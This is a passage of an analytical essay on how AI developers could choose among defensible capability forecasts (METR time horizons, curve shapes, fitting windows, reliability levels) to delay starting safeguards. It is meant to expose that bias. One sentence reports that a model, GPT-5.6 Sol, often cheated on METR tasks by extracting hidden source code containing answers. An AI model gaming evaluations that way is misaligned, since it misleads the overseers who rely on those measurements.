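Suppose a developer has N defensible forecasts whose dates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A forecast chosen at random would, on average, give the mean date. The latest of the N would give a later date on average, and the gap grows with both s and N. If the forecasts are independent, the expected gap is m × s, where m is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

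Real forecasts share data and assumptions, so they tend to be early or late together. Let r be the correlation between any two of them. The developer can't escape the part of the error that all the forecasts share by choosing among them. The part that differs between forecasts has standard deviation s√(1 − r), so

expected delay = m × s × √(1 − r)

With s = 4 months, the formula gives the following delays.

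| Forecasts to choose from (N) | m | Delay if independent (r = 0) | Delay if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.163 | 4.7 months | 3.3 months |
| 10 | 1.539 | 6.2 months | 4.4 months |
| 20 | 1.867 | 7.5 months | 5.3 months |

In the running example, suppose ten such forecasts have a mean date of 17 June 2027 and a correlation of 0.5. The latest of the ten dates is then expected to be 27 October 2027. A developer that reports that date can start work on the safeguard on 30 April 2027 instead of 19 December 2026.

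A developer can get most of this delay from a few forecasts. Five give three quarters of the delay that ten do, and going from ten to twenty adds less than a month when r is 0.5. Minor variants of one method add even less because they are highly correlated with forecasts the developer already has.

The incentive model assumed that the latest defensible date fell six months after the developer's best estimate. If the best estimate is the mean of ten independent forecasts with a standard deviation of four months, the latest forecast would fall about six months after it, on average. If the forecasts had a correlation of 0.5, the developer would need between 30 and 40 of them to produce the same gap.

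If s is estimated from the scatter among a developer's own forecasts, it already excludes the error those forecasts share, and multiplying by √(1 − r) would remove that error twice. The formula also probably understates the delay because it assumes a normal distribution. A predicted date comes from dividing a distance by a rate of progress, so uncertainty in the rate spreads the late dates further from the central one than the early dates. In the earlier example with a threshold 1.1 units away, the ends of the slope's confidence interval gave dates about four months before and five months after the central one.

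### Showing every specification

Leamer's remedy was to report how conclusions change with assumptions, instead of a single conclusion. Many-analyst studies do this, but they can require recruiting dozens of teams. For researchers who can't do that, Silberzahn and colleagues recommend a specification curve or a multiverse analysis, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*.

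To make a specification curve, an analyst lists the reasonable options for each analytical choice, runs every combination and plots the results in order of size. Marks below each result show which options produced it. A multiverse analysis also runs many combinations, but it starts with the different data sets an analyst could reasonably build from the same raw data. The analyst then reports the whole distribution of results.

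Combining two curves, three periods of past data, two metrics, two sets of models and two confidence levels would give 48 forecasts of a crossing date. If the developer published the third-latest date, a reader could ask why it preferred that method. Comparing the forecasts would also show which choice moves the date most.

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, object that multiverse analyses often include specifications that are not equally justified. They distinguish choices whose options are equally good from choices where one option is better, and from choices where the analyst can't tell. If an analyst treats inferior options as equals, the spread of results is a poor measure of the real uncertainty. It is standard to assume that the options are equal. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, a methods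 paper, notes that multiverse analysis assumes every processing method to be correct.

A developer could exploit this assumption. Suppose ten sound forecasts put the crossing between 12 and 18 months away. The developer reruns all ten with a slower curve that has little evidence behind it, keeping the other choices the same, and gets ten more dates between 24 and 30 months away. A published date of 20 months would then fall in the middle of the twenty forecasts, even though it is later than every sound one.

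The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat the number of specifications as evidence. Neither the median date nor a date's rank means much if the developer can add weak methods at will. The objection is even stronger against relying on the latest date, since one bad specification can set it. *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* similarly argues that Leamer's ranges are as arbitrary as the selective reporting they were meant to replace.

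The objection is weaker against the plot itself. If readers can see that every date beyond 18 months comes from the same curve, they can ask for evidence for that curve and ignore those dates if there is none. Removing weak specifications also requires judgment, and a developer doing it could discard the methods that give early dates. Someone with no stake in the date could decide more credibly which specifications to remove.

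### How a forecast differs from a research finding

A psychologist who needs a p-value below 0.05 can stop trying new analyses once she gets one, but a developer that benefits from delay has no such fixed target. False-positive rates therefore have no direct counterpart in forecasting, and bias is better measured in months.

Economists also found a remedy in better research designs, but forecasters can't easily copy it. *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* credits these designs, especially real and natural experiments, with most of the field's progress since Leamer's critique, and gives sensitivity analysis a smaller role. An experiment can make the choice of control variables less important, but nobody can run an experiment today on the models that developers will build next year.

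Simmons and colleagues note that false findings persist partly because a failed replication is never conclusive. Forecasters have an advantage here, because a predicted crossing date can eventually be shown to be wrong, provided someone can detect the crossing.

It takes several crossings to tell a biased method from bad luck, though. An unbiased method whose errors have a standard deviation of four months will still be at least 4.4 months late about one time in seven. If a developer's forecasts were late by an average of 4.4 months across four independent crossings, the standard error of that average would be only two months. Chance would then be a much weaker explanation, but the developer would already have been late with four safeguards.

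A scientist can correct a false finding after a failed replication, but a developer can't recover the time it needed to build a safeguard. In the running example, the developer starts work on 30 April 2027 and needs 180 days. Models cross the threshold on 17 June, 48 days later, so the safeguard will be 132 days late.

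## The choice of curve and of the period it is fitted to

The running example uses an exponential curve and a doubling time estimated from models released since 2023. A developer could defend a different curve or a different period. With the same starting horizon and threshold, the forecast date for crossing the threshold ranges from January 2027 to April 2028 depending on which of METR's published doubling times is used, and some curves never reach the threshold.

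### Four kinds of growth

The functional form is the shape of the curve an analyst fits to past progress. In the formulas below, H is the time horizon, H₀ is its value today and t is the number of days from now.

- Linear growth adds the same number of hours every day: H(t) = H₀ + bt
- Exponential growth doubles the horizon every d days: H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)
- Hyperbolic growth speeds up so much that it reaches infinity on a finite date t₀. Applied to the logarithm of the horizon, it is log₂ H(t) = a + b/(t₀ − t)
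- S-shaped growth starts out almost exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling L: H(t) = L / (1 + (L/H₀ − 1)e^(−rt))

Because exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, two analysts can describe the same forecast as linear and as exponential.

In the table below, every curve starts at the running example's 12 hours on 5 February 2026 and initially grows at the example's rate of one doubling every 131 days. The parameters that would have to be estimated from data, such as the ceilings, are invented.

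| Curve | Horizon after 131 days | Days to 167 hours | Predicted crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, infinite after four years | 25.7 hours | 371 | 11 February 2027 |
| Exponential | 24.0 hours | 497 | 17 June 2027 |
| S-curve, ceiling 400 hours | 23.8 hours | 575 | 3 September 2027 |
| S-curve, ceiling 200 hours | 23.5 hours | 776 | 22 March 2028 |
| S-curve, ceiling 160 hours | 23.4 hours | none | never |
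| Linear | 20.3 hours | 2,437 | 8 October 2032 |

The S-curve dates come from solving its formula for the time at which the horizon reaches the threshold K:

t* = (1/r) × ln[K(L − H₀) / (H₀(L − K))]

As the curve's ceiling falls towards the threshold, the forecast date moves later without limit. If the ceiling is at or below the threshold, the curve never reaches it, so a forecast trigger based on that curve would never start the safeguard.

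After 131 days, the hyperbolic curve, the exponential and all three S-curves are within 10% of each other. The confidence intervals on measured horizons often extend by a factor of two in both directions, as METR (2026) noted in March, so a new measurement in June 2026 could not have shown which curve was right. If the hyperbolic curve was right, the developer would by then have only two months left to start work, because the example's 180-day lead time makes 15 August 2026 the latest start.

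Past data can rule out the linear curve. METR found that an exponential curve fit the data for models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. It also rejects S-curves, both because it has seen no slowdown and because, as the table illustrates, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings while growth still looks exponential.

### Testing the curves on later data

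A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly. A better test is to fit each curve to only the early data and check how well it predicts the later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves this way on four measures of capability. Epoch AI fitted every curve to a handful of early models, measured its errors on later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors up to six months ahead.

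Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four measures, relative to a single straight line fitted to data from 2023 onward. The three were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best predictor across them was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, started from a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024.

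On the fourth measure, an index built from the WeirdML V2 benchmark, a single straight line did best. Models taking this benchmark get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers' recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change of pace would be hard to detect.

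The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can train models more easily because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much. A developer whose threshold concerned help with biological weapons could fairly argue for a slower curve, but it would need data on that ability to say how much slower.

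Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The study is also a weak test of whether progress will slow down. None of the eight curves has a ceiling, and all but the two broken lines require growth to be steady or to accelerate. Epoch AI scored predictions at most a year ahead, but the crossing in the running example is 16 months away.

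A separate Bayesian reanalysis of METR's task results, covering models up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, tried four shapes for the growth of models' underlying ability: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a saturating curve, which levels off. All four fitted about equally well, with the same Brier score of 0.067 (a measure of error in probability forecasts). But the saturating curve almost never reached a horizon of one month, the threshold in the running example, while the other three eventually did. A METR researcher suggested that data from older models would distinguish between the curves, but after the author added data back to 2019, the four still fitted about equally well.

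These two analyses are compatible. The evidence for a speed-up after 2024 is fairly good, but it doesn't establish what will happen next. An analyst's forecast still depends largely on which curve she thought likely to begin with, and a developer can sincerely believe in the curve that suits its interests.

### The case for a ceiling

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's data support a plateau at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a simple S-curve to 15 record-setting models, the latest being GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, fell on 6 June 2025. On that curve, progress had been slowing for eight months when the paper appeared in February 2026.

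They also give a reason to expect a plateau. Their second model treats a system's horizon as the product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here "base" is the ability of the underlying language model and "reasoning" is what training in step-by-step reasoning adds. Each follows its own S-curve, with estimated inflection points of 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

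Ge and colleagues prove that a product of staggered S-curves can keep growing roughly exponentially, at a declining rate, until the last one passes its inflection point. A long record of exponential growth therefore doesn't show that the growth will continue, because it may have depended on a new technology arriving each time an old one levelled off. They say that people who know the field should judge whether another advance on the scale of reasoning will arrive next. A developer that used their curve to set a safeguard date would be assuming that no such advance will arrive.

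The simple S-curve fits much better on paper, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair. They measured the errors on the same data they used for fitting, and they measured them in minutes, which is what their curve minimizes, while METR's curve minimizes errors in the logarithm. In minutes, the few models with the longest horizons dominate the result. They describe their aim as showing how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. *Position*, *Position*

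 being short for *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, is the later version for the machine-learning conference ICML. It keeps the claim and calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

### What later models did

Measurements soon cast doubt on the simple S-curve. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. O3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 94 minutes and Grok 4 (July 2025) had one of 109 minutes, according to the estimates of the time, which METR (2026) lists. A curve with its inflection point between them in June would level off at roughly three and a half hours. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes in December 2025, two months before the paper appeared, and the paper's data do not include it. That estimate was very imprecise, with an interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes, but Claude Opus 4.6 followed at about 12 hours.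 Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists this episode first among slowdowns that forecasters predicted too early, ahead of forecasts for solar power and birth rates.

METR's long-run exponential also did badly here. With a doubling time of 196 days, the time horizon would have grown from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes to less than four hours by February 2026. A change in METR's tasks explains some of the gap between that forecast and the actual figure of 12 hours, but probably not most of it.

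The two-part model predicted a plateau only after July 2026, and by then the 16-hour limit of METR's tasks had made progress harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's frequent cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the answer.

Neither METR's results nor OpenAI's look like a plateau. In November, METR released *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, while models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reported that the best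 models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

It is less clear whether growth was steady or accelerating. METR warned that its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up may partly reflect an unusually slow earlier period, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump followed by growth at the old rate, but thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI's progress on real research tasks inside OpenAI was much slower from June to October than METR's trend implied.

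A developer in March 2026 would therefore have struggled to defend a ceiling of a few hours, but it could have defended one of several hundred hours because no data existed at that level. A ceiling of 400 hours would have given it another 78 days.

Astral Codex Ten proposes that people who don't understand what drives a trend should, by default, expect it to last about as long again as it already has. Under this rule, a trend that has lasted T years has a chance of s/(T + s) of ending within the next s years. If the trend in AI began in 2019, the chance that it ends within two years is 22%. If the relevant trend began with reasoning models, it was only 1.4 years old in February 2026, and the chance is 59%. The estimate depends on when the analyst thinks the trend began, which is also the main question in choosing a fitting window.

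### How far back to look

The fitting window is the period whose data an analyst uses to estimate the trend. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reported a doubling time of about seven months (207 days) since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR published new estimates for three windows. Each row below applies one doubling time to the running example.

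| Estimate | Doubling time | Days to 167 hours | Predicted crossing date | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, since 2019 | 207 days | 786 | 1 April 2028 | 4 October 2027 |
| January 2026, since 2019 | 196.5 days | 746 | 21 February 2028 | 25 August 2027 |
| January 2026, since 2023 | 130.8 days | 497 | 17 June 2027 | 19 December 2026 |
| January 2026, since 2024 | 88.6 days | 337 | 8 January 2027 | 12 July 2026 |

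The dates differ by up to 15 months, although every row uses an exponential curve and figures from the same organization. If the trend since 2024 continued and the developer had relied on the 2025 paper, the developer would start work on the safeguard nine months after models had crossed the threshold.

For the window since 2023, the confidence interval runs from 107 to 161 days, which puts the crossing between 406 and 612 days away. The estimates for the other two windows both fall outside this interval, so the confidence interval around a single estimate doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of window.

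The forecast also depends on which edition of the data is used. On METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, which would put the crossing 628 days away instead of 497. The new edition has 228 tasks instead of 170, and its estimates are lower for some older models and higher for recent ones. METR considers the new set an improvement, so a developer would struggle to justify the old figure after January 2026, though a policy written in 2025 could still contain it.

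The running example's starting value of 12 hours includes METR's correction of March 2026, but all the doubling times in the table predate it. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less, so by itself it would lengthen the doubling times slightly. A chart by Poleg, based on a later METR results file with models up to April 2026, gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. The mismatch makes little difference in practice, since using 129 days moves the crossing only a week earlier than in the example.

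### The case for each window

A long window reduces noise in the estimated slope. If developers release models at a steady rate and each measurement is equally noisy, halving the window makes the standard error of the slope almost three times as large (2^1.5), because the fit uses half as many models over half the time. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR's first hint of a speed-up in 2024 came from only six data points. A long window also averages over several changes in how developers build models, which is useful if such changes will keep happening at irregular intervals.

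A trend fitted to a short period reflects a real change in the rate of progress sooner. If reasoning models permanently raised that rate, including data from 2019 will pull the estimate towards the old, slower rate. Evidence from Epoch AI supports this view, as does Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon.

The window since 2023 is a compromise, but it is the longest for which METR's estimate uses only its new tasks. METR did not remeasure any models from before 2023 on those tasks, so its estimate since 2019 combines old and new measurements.

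Ho and colleagues tested how badly a longer trend can fail. Using the data available at the start of September 2024, they extended the straight-line trend in their capability score by a year and compared the forecast with what happened. To make the test as hard as possible, they chose a date just before reasoning models appeared. The trend only slightly underestimated progress over the following year.

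This is reassuring for long windows, since even a major change in technique didn't make the forecast badly wrong within a year. But the forecast error caused by a wrong slope grows in proportion to time, and many safeguard forecasts extend further than that. The forecast also erred in the direction that delays safeguards. A developer can choose a long window for good statistical reasons and still benefit from its tendency to lag when progress speeds up.

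A doubling of the horizon also may not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through most of the easy range in 2024, so a critic could argue that the shortest window starts with easy gains, but METR's published horizons closely match Nguyen and Fithian's own estimates of underlying ability, which weakens this objection. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

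### Broken lines

When an analyst splits a trend at a breakpoint, only the later part determines the forecast. The analyst is therefore choosing a period as well as a curve. Epoch AI's pair of lines, for example, gives the same forecast as a single line fitted only to reasoning models.

Ho and colleagues used an algorithm to locate the breakpoint in their capability score, which it placed in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95. In the earlier example, the threshold 1.1 units away would be crossed in 19 months at the later slope, compared with 24 months on the single line of 0.55 units a year.

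A developer could reasonably defend either date. Ho and colleagues count a speed-up as detected only if the later slope is at least twice the earlier one, so an analyst applying their rule strictly would find no acceleration and might keep the single line. The rule also falsely reported a speed-up 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none. But ignoring the break because it missed the cutoff by 0.05 would put the predicted crossing five months later.

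A forecast can also assume a change of pace that hasn't happened yet. *METR Time Horizons* reports that progress has recently been much faster but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers already spend a sizable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, the training method behind much of the recent gain. If the developer in the running example accepts METR's doubling time since 2024 but assumes that the pace will return to the long-run 196.5 days on 1 July 2026, the predicted crossing moves from 8 January to 28 August 2027. If it assumes the slowdown will come on 1 October 2026, the crossing is on 8 May 2027. Moving the assumed slowdown one day earlier delays the predicted crossing by 1.2 days, and in March 2026 the developer has no data that anyone could use to check the date it picks.

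## The choice of metric and of the models counted

Every date so far starts from METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of 12 hours. Other defensible analyses of the same test results give 5 to 8 hours. Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% reduces the horizon to between one and two hours. With the running example's doubling time held at 131 days, these choices can move the predicted crossing from June 2027 to July 2028. The developer also chooses which models to count.

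### From test results to a time horizon

In a note of 20 March 2026, METR explained how it calculates time horizons and tested how far the results depend on the method. Each model typically attempts each of about 230 tasks eight times, and every attempt either passes or fails. METR assumes that a model's chance of success, p, falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

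Here t is the time the task takes a human, and METR estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and gives a task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks.

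The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If the 50% horizon h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 1.5 hours when β is 2/3 and 3 hours when β is 1. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore have quite different 80% horizons.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake by removing a regularization penalty on β² that had made every curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve passes through 50% at a longer task length, so removing the penalty lowered their 50% horizons by up to 20%. The change generally raised 80% horizons.

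Without the correction, the running example's starting horizon could have been as high as 15 hours, which would have put the crossing on 6 May 2027, 42 days earlier. Fixing a real mistake gave developers a later date. METR found this mistake itself, but a developer has more reason to look for errors whose correction delays the forecast crossing than for errors whose correction brings it forward.

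### Other analyses of the same results

METR's curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task. Models sometimes do, which makes the whole fitted curve shallower. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as passed, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. Under METR's standard method, these strictly better results would have moved the crossing in the running example 54 days later.

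METR tried about a dozen alternatives that are less sensitive to such failures. Some allowed for a small chance of failure on any task, some used curves with thicker tails, and some averaged success rates over tasks of similar length. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

METR compared the methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. Giving every model the same slope β produced the best predictions. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis confirmed this, with a shared slope beating METR's original method on 11 of 12 measures. Judging by METR's figures, a shared slope gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8.4 hours and puts the crossing 68 days later. A developer could choose a shared slope for purely statistical reasons, so choosing a method that gives a later date is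 not in itself suspicious.

The list of tasks matters even more for Opus 4.6. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and a developer could train on them, deliberately or not. On the private tasks alone, its 50% horizon is 7 hours 11 minutes instead of 11 hours 59 minutes. Most other models' horizons change by only 5–10%.

Almost all of the difference comes from a few research engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorized the research engineering tasks. METR considers the high scores legitimate, since Opus 4.6 is particularly good at this type of task, but it also says that using only private tasks would have been reasonable.

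Task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The lengths of the tasks that appear longest are therefore probably overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR estimated the size of this effect by adding more noise, measuring how the horizon changed and extrapolating back to zero noise. This gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR warns against relying on the number, because adding noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

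The table carries these values through the running example. Each row changes only the starting horizon.

| Analysis of Opus 4.6's results | Starting horizon | Predicted crossing date | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon before the correction, at most | 15 hours | 6 May 2027 | 42 days earlier |
| Corrected 50% horizon | 12 hours | 17 June 2027 | none |
| Same slope for every model | 8.4 hours | 24 August 2027 | 68 days later |
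| Largest reduction from another curve | 7.8 hours | 6 September 2027 | 81 days later |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7.6 hours | 10 September 2027 | 85 days later |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 22 September 2027 | 97 days later |
| Private tasks, noise adjustment and a 0.5% minimum failure rate | 5.2 hours | 24 November 2027 | 160 days later |

Most of the alternatives give later dates. One exception is using the ordinary mean, rather than METR's geometric mean, to average several people's times on the same task. A January 2026 note by a main author of METR's original paper estimates that the ordinary mean would be about 25% higher. If that made every task 25% longer, the crossing would come 42 days earlier.

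METR answers that reasonable choices of method generally leave the estimate inside its confidence interval. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. Every starting value in the table falls within it. METR thinks the biggest uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite, a source of uncertainty the interval already covers.

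This is a good answer to the claim that METR's estimates are worthless, but a developer can still choose the latest date. The two ends of the interval put the crossing on 30 July 2026 and 29 November 2027. A developer that uses a single starting value can pick any method in the table and truthfully say that its number is consistent with METR's. The interval also extends much further towards an early crossing than a late one. To be ready by 30 July 2026, the developer would have had to start work on 31 January, five days before Anthropic released the model.

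### Requiring 80% reliability

The best published 80% horizon in April 2026 was about 1.5 hours, an eighth of the 12 hours in the running example. If the developer keeps the same start date, threshold and doubling time but requires 80% reliability, the crossing moves back 392 days, from 17 June 2027 to 13 July 2028, and the latest start moves to 15 January 2028. METR's March figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6 itself, which would add another seven weeks to the delay.

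The size of the delay follows from the formula for the 80% horizon. Going from 50% to 80% divides the horizon by 4^(1/β), which costs 2/β doublings, so

delay = (2/β) × d

where d is the doubling time. With β at 2/3 the delay is three doublings, and with β at 1 it is two, or 262 days. If every model has the same slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon and both double at the same rate. Published comparisons roughly agree. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, a critical essay, notes that METR's 80% figures show a similar rate of improvement at a much lower level. *BRIDGE* (2026), which infers task lengths from models' results instead of timing people, puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, with a doubling time of about seven months. A ratio of a third would make the delay in the running example 207 days.

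The effect of the choice of curve also depends on the reliability level. METR's alternative curves lower 50% horizons and often raise 80% horizons. Switching to one of them therefore gives a later date to a developer with a 50% threshold, but a developer with an 80% threshold would often get a later date by keeping METR's standard curve. If an alternative curve doubled the 80% horizon to 3 hours, the delay would shrink from 392 days to 262.

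The right success rate depends on the harm. A company that gives a model an unsupervised project may need it to be very reliable. In its January note, METR says that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. But an attacker who can easily try again can use a much less reliable model. Ten independent attempts with a 20% chance each would give an 89% chance of at least one success. On the curve with β at 2/3, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success has a 96-hour horizon at 20%. The 20% horizon would reach 167 hours on 20 May 2026, which is too soon for a safeguard with a lead time of 180 days.

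Retrying probably helps less than that calculation assumes. When a model attempted the same METR task several times, the attempts all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, while Nguyen and Fithian calculate that independent attempts would have done so in about 60%. The 20% and 80% horizons are also not separate measurements, because both come from a curve with only two parameters, where a change in one part shifts the rest.

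The metric stops working at very high reliability. According to METR, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. If 2% of the tasks were broken or unfair, no model could score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. A developer that required 99% reliability could say that no measurement showed its models crossing the threshold, however capable they became.

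### Errors of level and errors of slope

Changing the metric shifts the crossing date by the same amount at every threshold, whereas changing the fitting window shifts it more at higher thresholds. In the formula for the crossing date, multiplying the starting horizon by a factor f changes the time to crossing by log₂(f) × d, where d is the doubling time. Using the private-task value delays the crossing by 97 days, whether the threshold is a working month of 167 hours or a working year of 2,000 hours. Adding ten days to the doubling time delays it by 38 days at the first threshold and 74 at the second.

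A fixed delay can still be serious. If 12 hours is the right starting value and the developer uses 7 hours 11 minutes, the safeguard will be ready 97 days after models cross the threshold. The safeguard for each later threshold on the same trend will also be 97 days late.

The delay is constant only if the doubling time stays the same, though. Using private tasks lowers the newest model's horizon and barely changes most others, so a developer that refits the trend will also get a longer doubling time. A line through just two models illustrates this. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes. If that value doesn't change, a line from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 gives a doubling time of 141 days with Opus 4.6 at 12 hours and 157 days with it at 7 hours 11 minutes. The crossing moves 175 days later, whereas the lower horizon for Opus 4.6 would have moved it only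 105 days if the doubling time had stayed at 141 days. A fit to many models would change less, because one model has less influence on it.

### Changes of scale and version

Extrapolation assumes that the metric has the same scale throughout. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many abilities only seemed to appear suddenly in larger models because researchers used all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model must get every one right. If its accuracy on each step rises steadily from 80% to 85%, 90% and 95% over three years, its score on the whole task rises from 1% to 4%, 12% and 36%. A developer that drew a straight line through the first two scores would expect the rise from 4% to 36% to take almost twelve years instead of two.

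In 2024, Du and colleagues reported that some abilities stay at the level of guessing until a model's training error falls below a certain point, even when the scoring gives partial credit. Scoring therefore explains only some sudden jumps in measured ability. Whatever causes a jump, an all-or-nothing score on a hard task is a poor choice for a safeguard forecast, because it can stay close to zero until shortly before the model crosses the capability threshold.

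Switching to a new version of a test can also change the apparent rate of progress. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), a preprint with evidence up to August, compared seven models that METR had measured on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its tasks. On a logarithmic scale, the fitted slope between the two versions was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). Models one doubling apart on the old version were therefore about 1.2 doublings apart on the new one, which makes progress look about a fifth faster.

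METR's own doubling times fit this. On the old tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days for models since 2023. Dividing that by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to its estimate of 131 days on the new tasks. Most of the difference between the two estimates could therefore come from the change of tasks rather than from faster improvement in the models. A developer still can't tell from this which version is right. A threshold of 167 hours in a policy written for version 1.0 may also represent a different level of ability on version 1.1.

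Costa's estimate uses only seven models. Leaving out one at a time gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275, and he calculates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 models measured on both versions. His method also treats the old measurements as exact, which they aren't.

His second comparison shows that even the size of a version effect depends on the scale. He took six models with scores on both MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with different questions and answer options. The slope between the tests was 1.312 in percentage points and 0.976 in log-odds, a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. Both scales are common, so an analyst who joins the two series could report that progress is about 30% faster on the new test or that it is about the same.

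METR changed its tasks again in its November 2026 update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task lengths are doubling every 3.6 months. The running example's March forecast gives a horizon of about 36 hours for early September, when OpenAI began releasing that model. This is close to the reported result, but the new result comes from different tasks, so the agreement is little evidence that the forecast was accurate unless the two sets of tasks share a scale.

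Restarting the forecast from 40 hours with a doubling time of 3.6 months puts the crossing on about 17 April 2027. The developer would then have needed to start work on 19 October 2026, a month before METR published the update. Keeping the March forecast because the old and new tasks were not comparable would be statistically respectable, and it would give the developer another two months.

Before the November update, METR's longest tasks took humans about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty for AI may not keep rising with human time in the same way on longer tasks. If difficulty barely rises between 30 and 167 hours, models could pass through that range quickly, but if it rises steeply, they could take much longer than the trend implies.

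The kind of task matters more than the version. According to METR's January note, horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and research tasks. If horizons for both kinds of task grow at the same rate, a forecast based on visual computer use puts the crossing about two years later. Naam finds that horizons for real research work at OpenAI are much shorter than on benchmarks and also grow more slowly, so his argument concerns both kinds of error.

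METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reported. A developer with a threshold for automated AI research could reasonably prefer such tasks, since research involves judgment. But while every attempt fails, there is no trend to extrapolate, so the developer can't use these tasks to forecast when to start a safeguard, even if they are the best measure of the harm in question.

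### Which models to count

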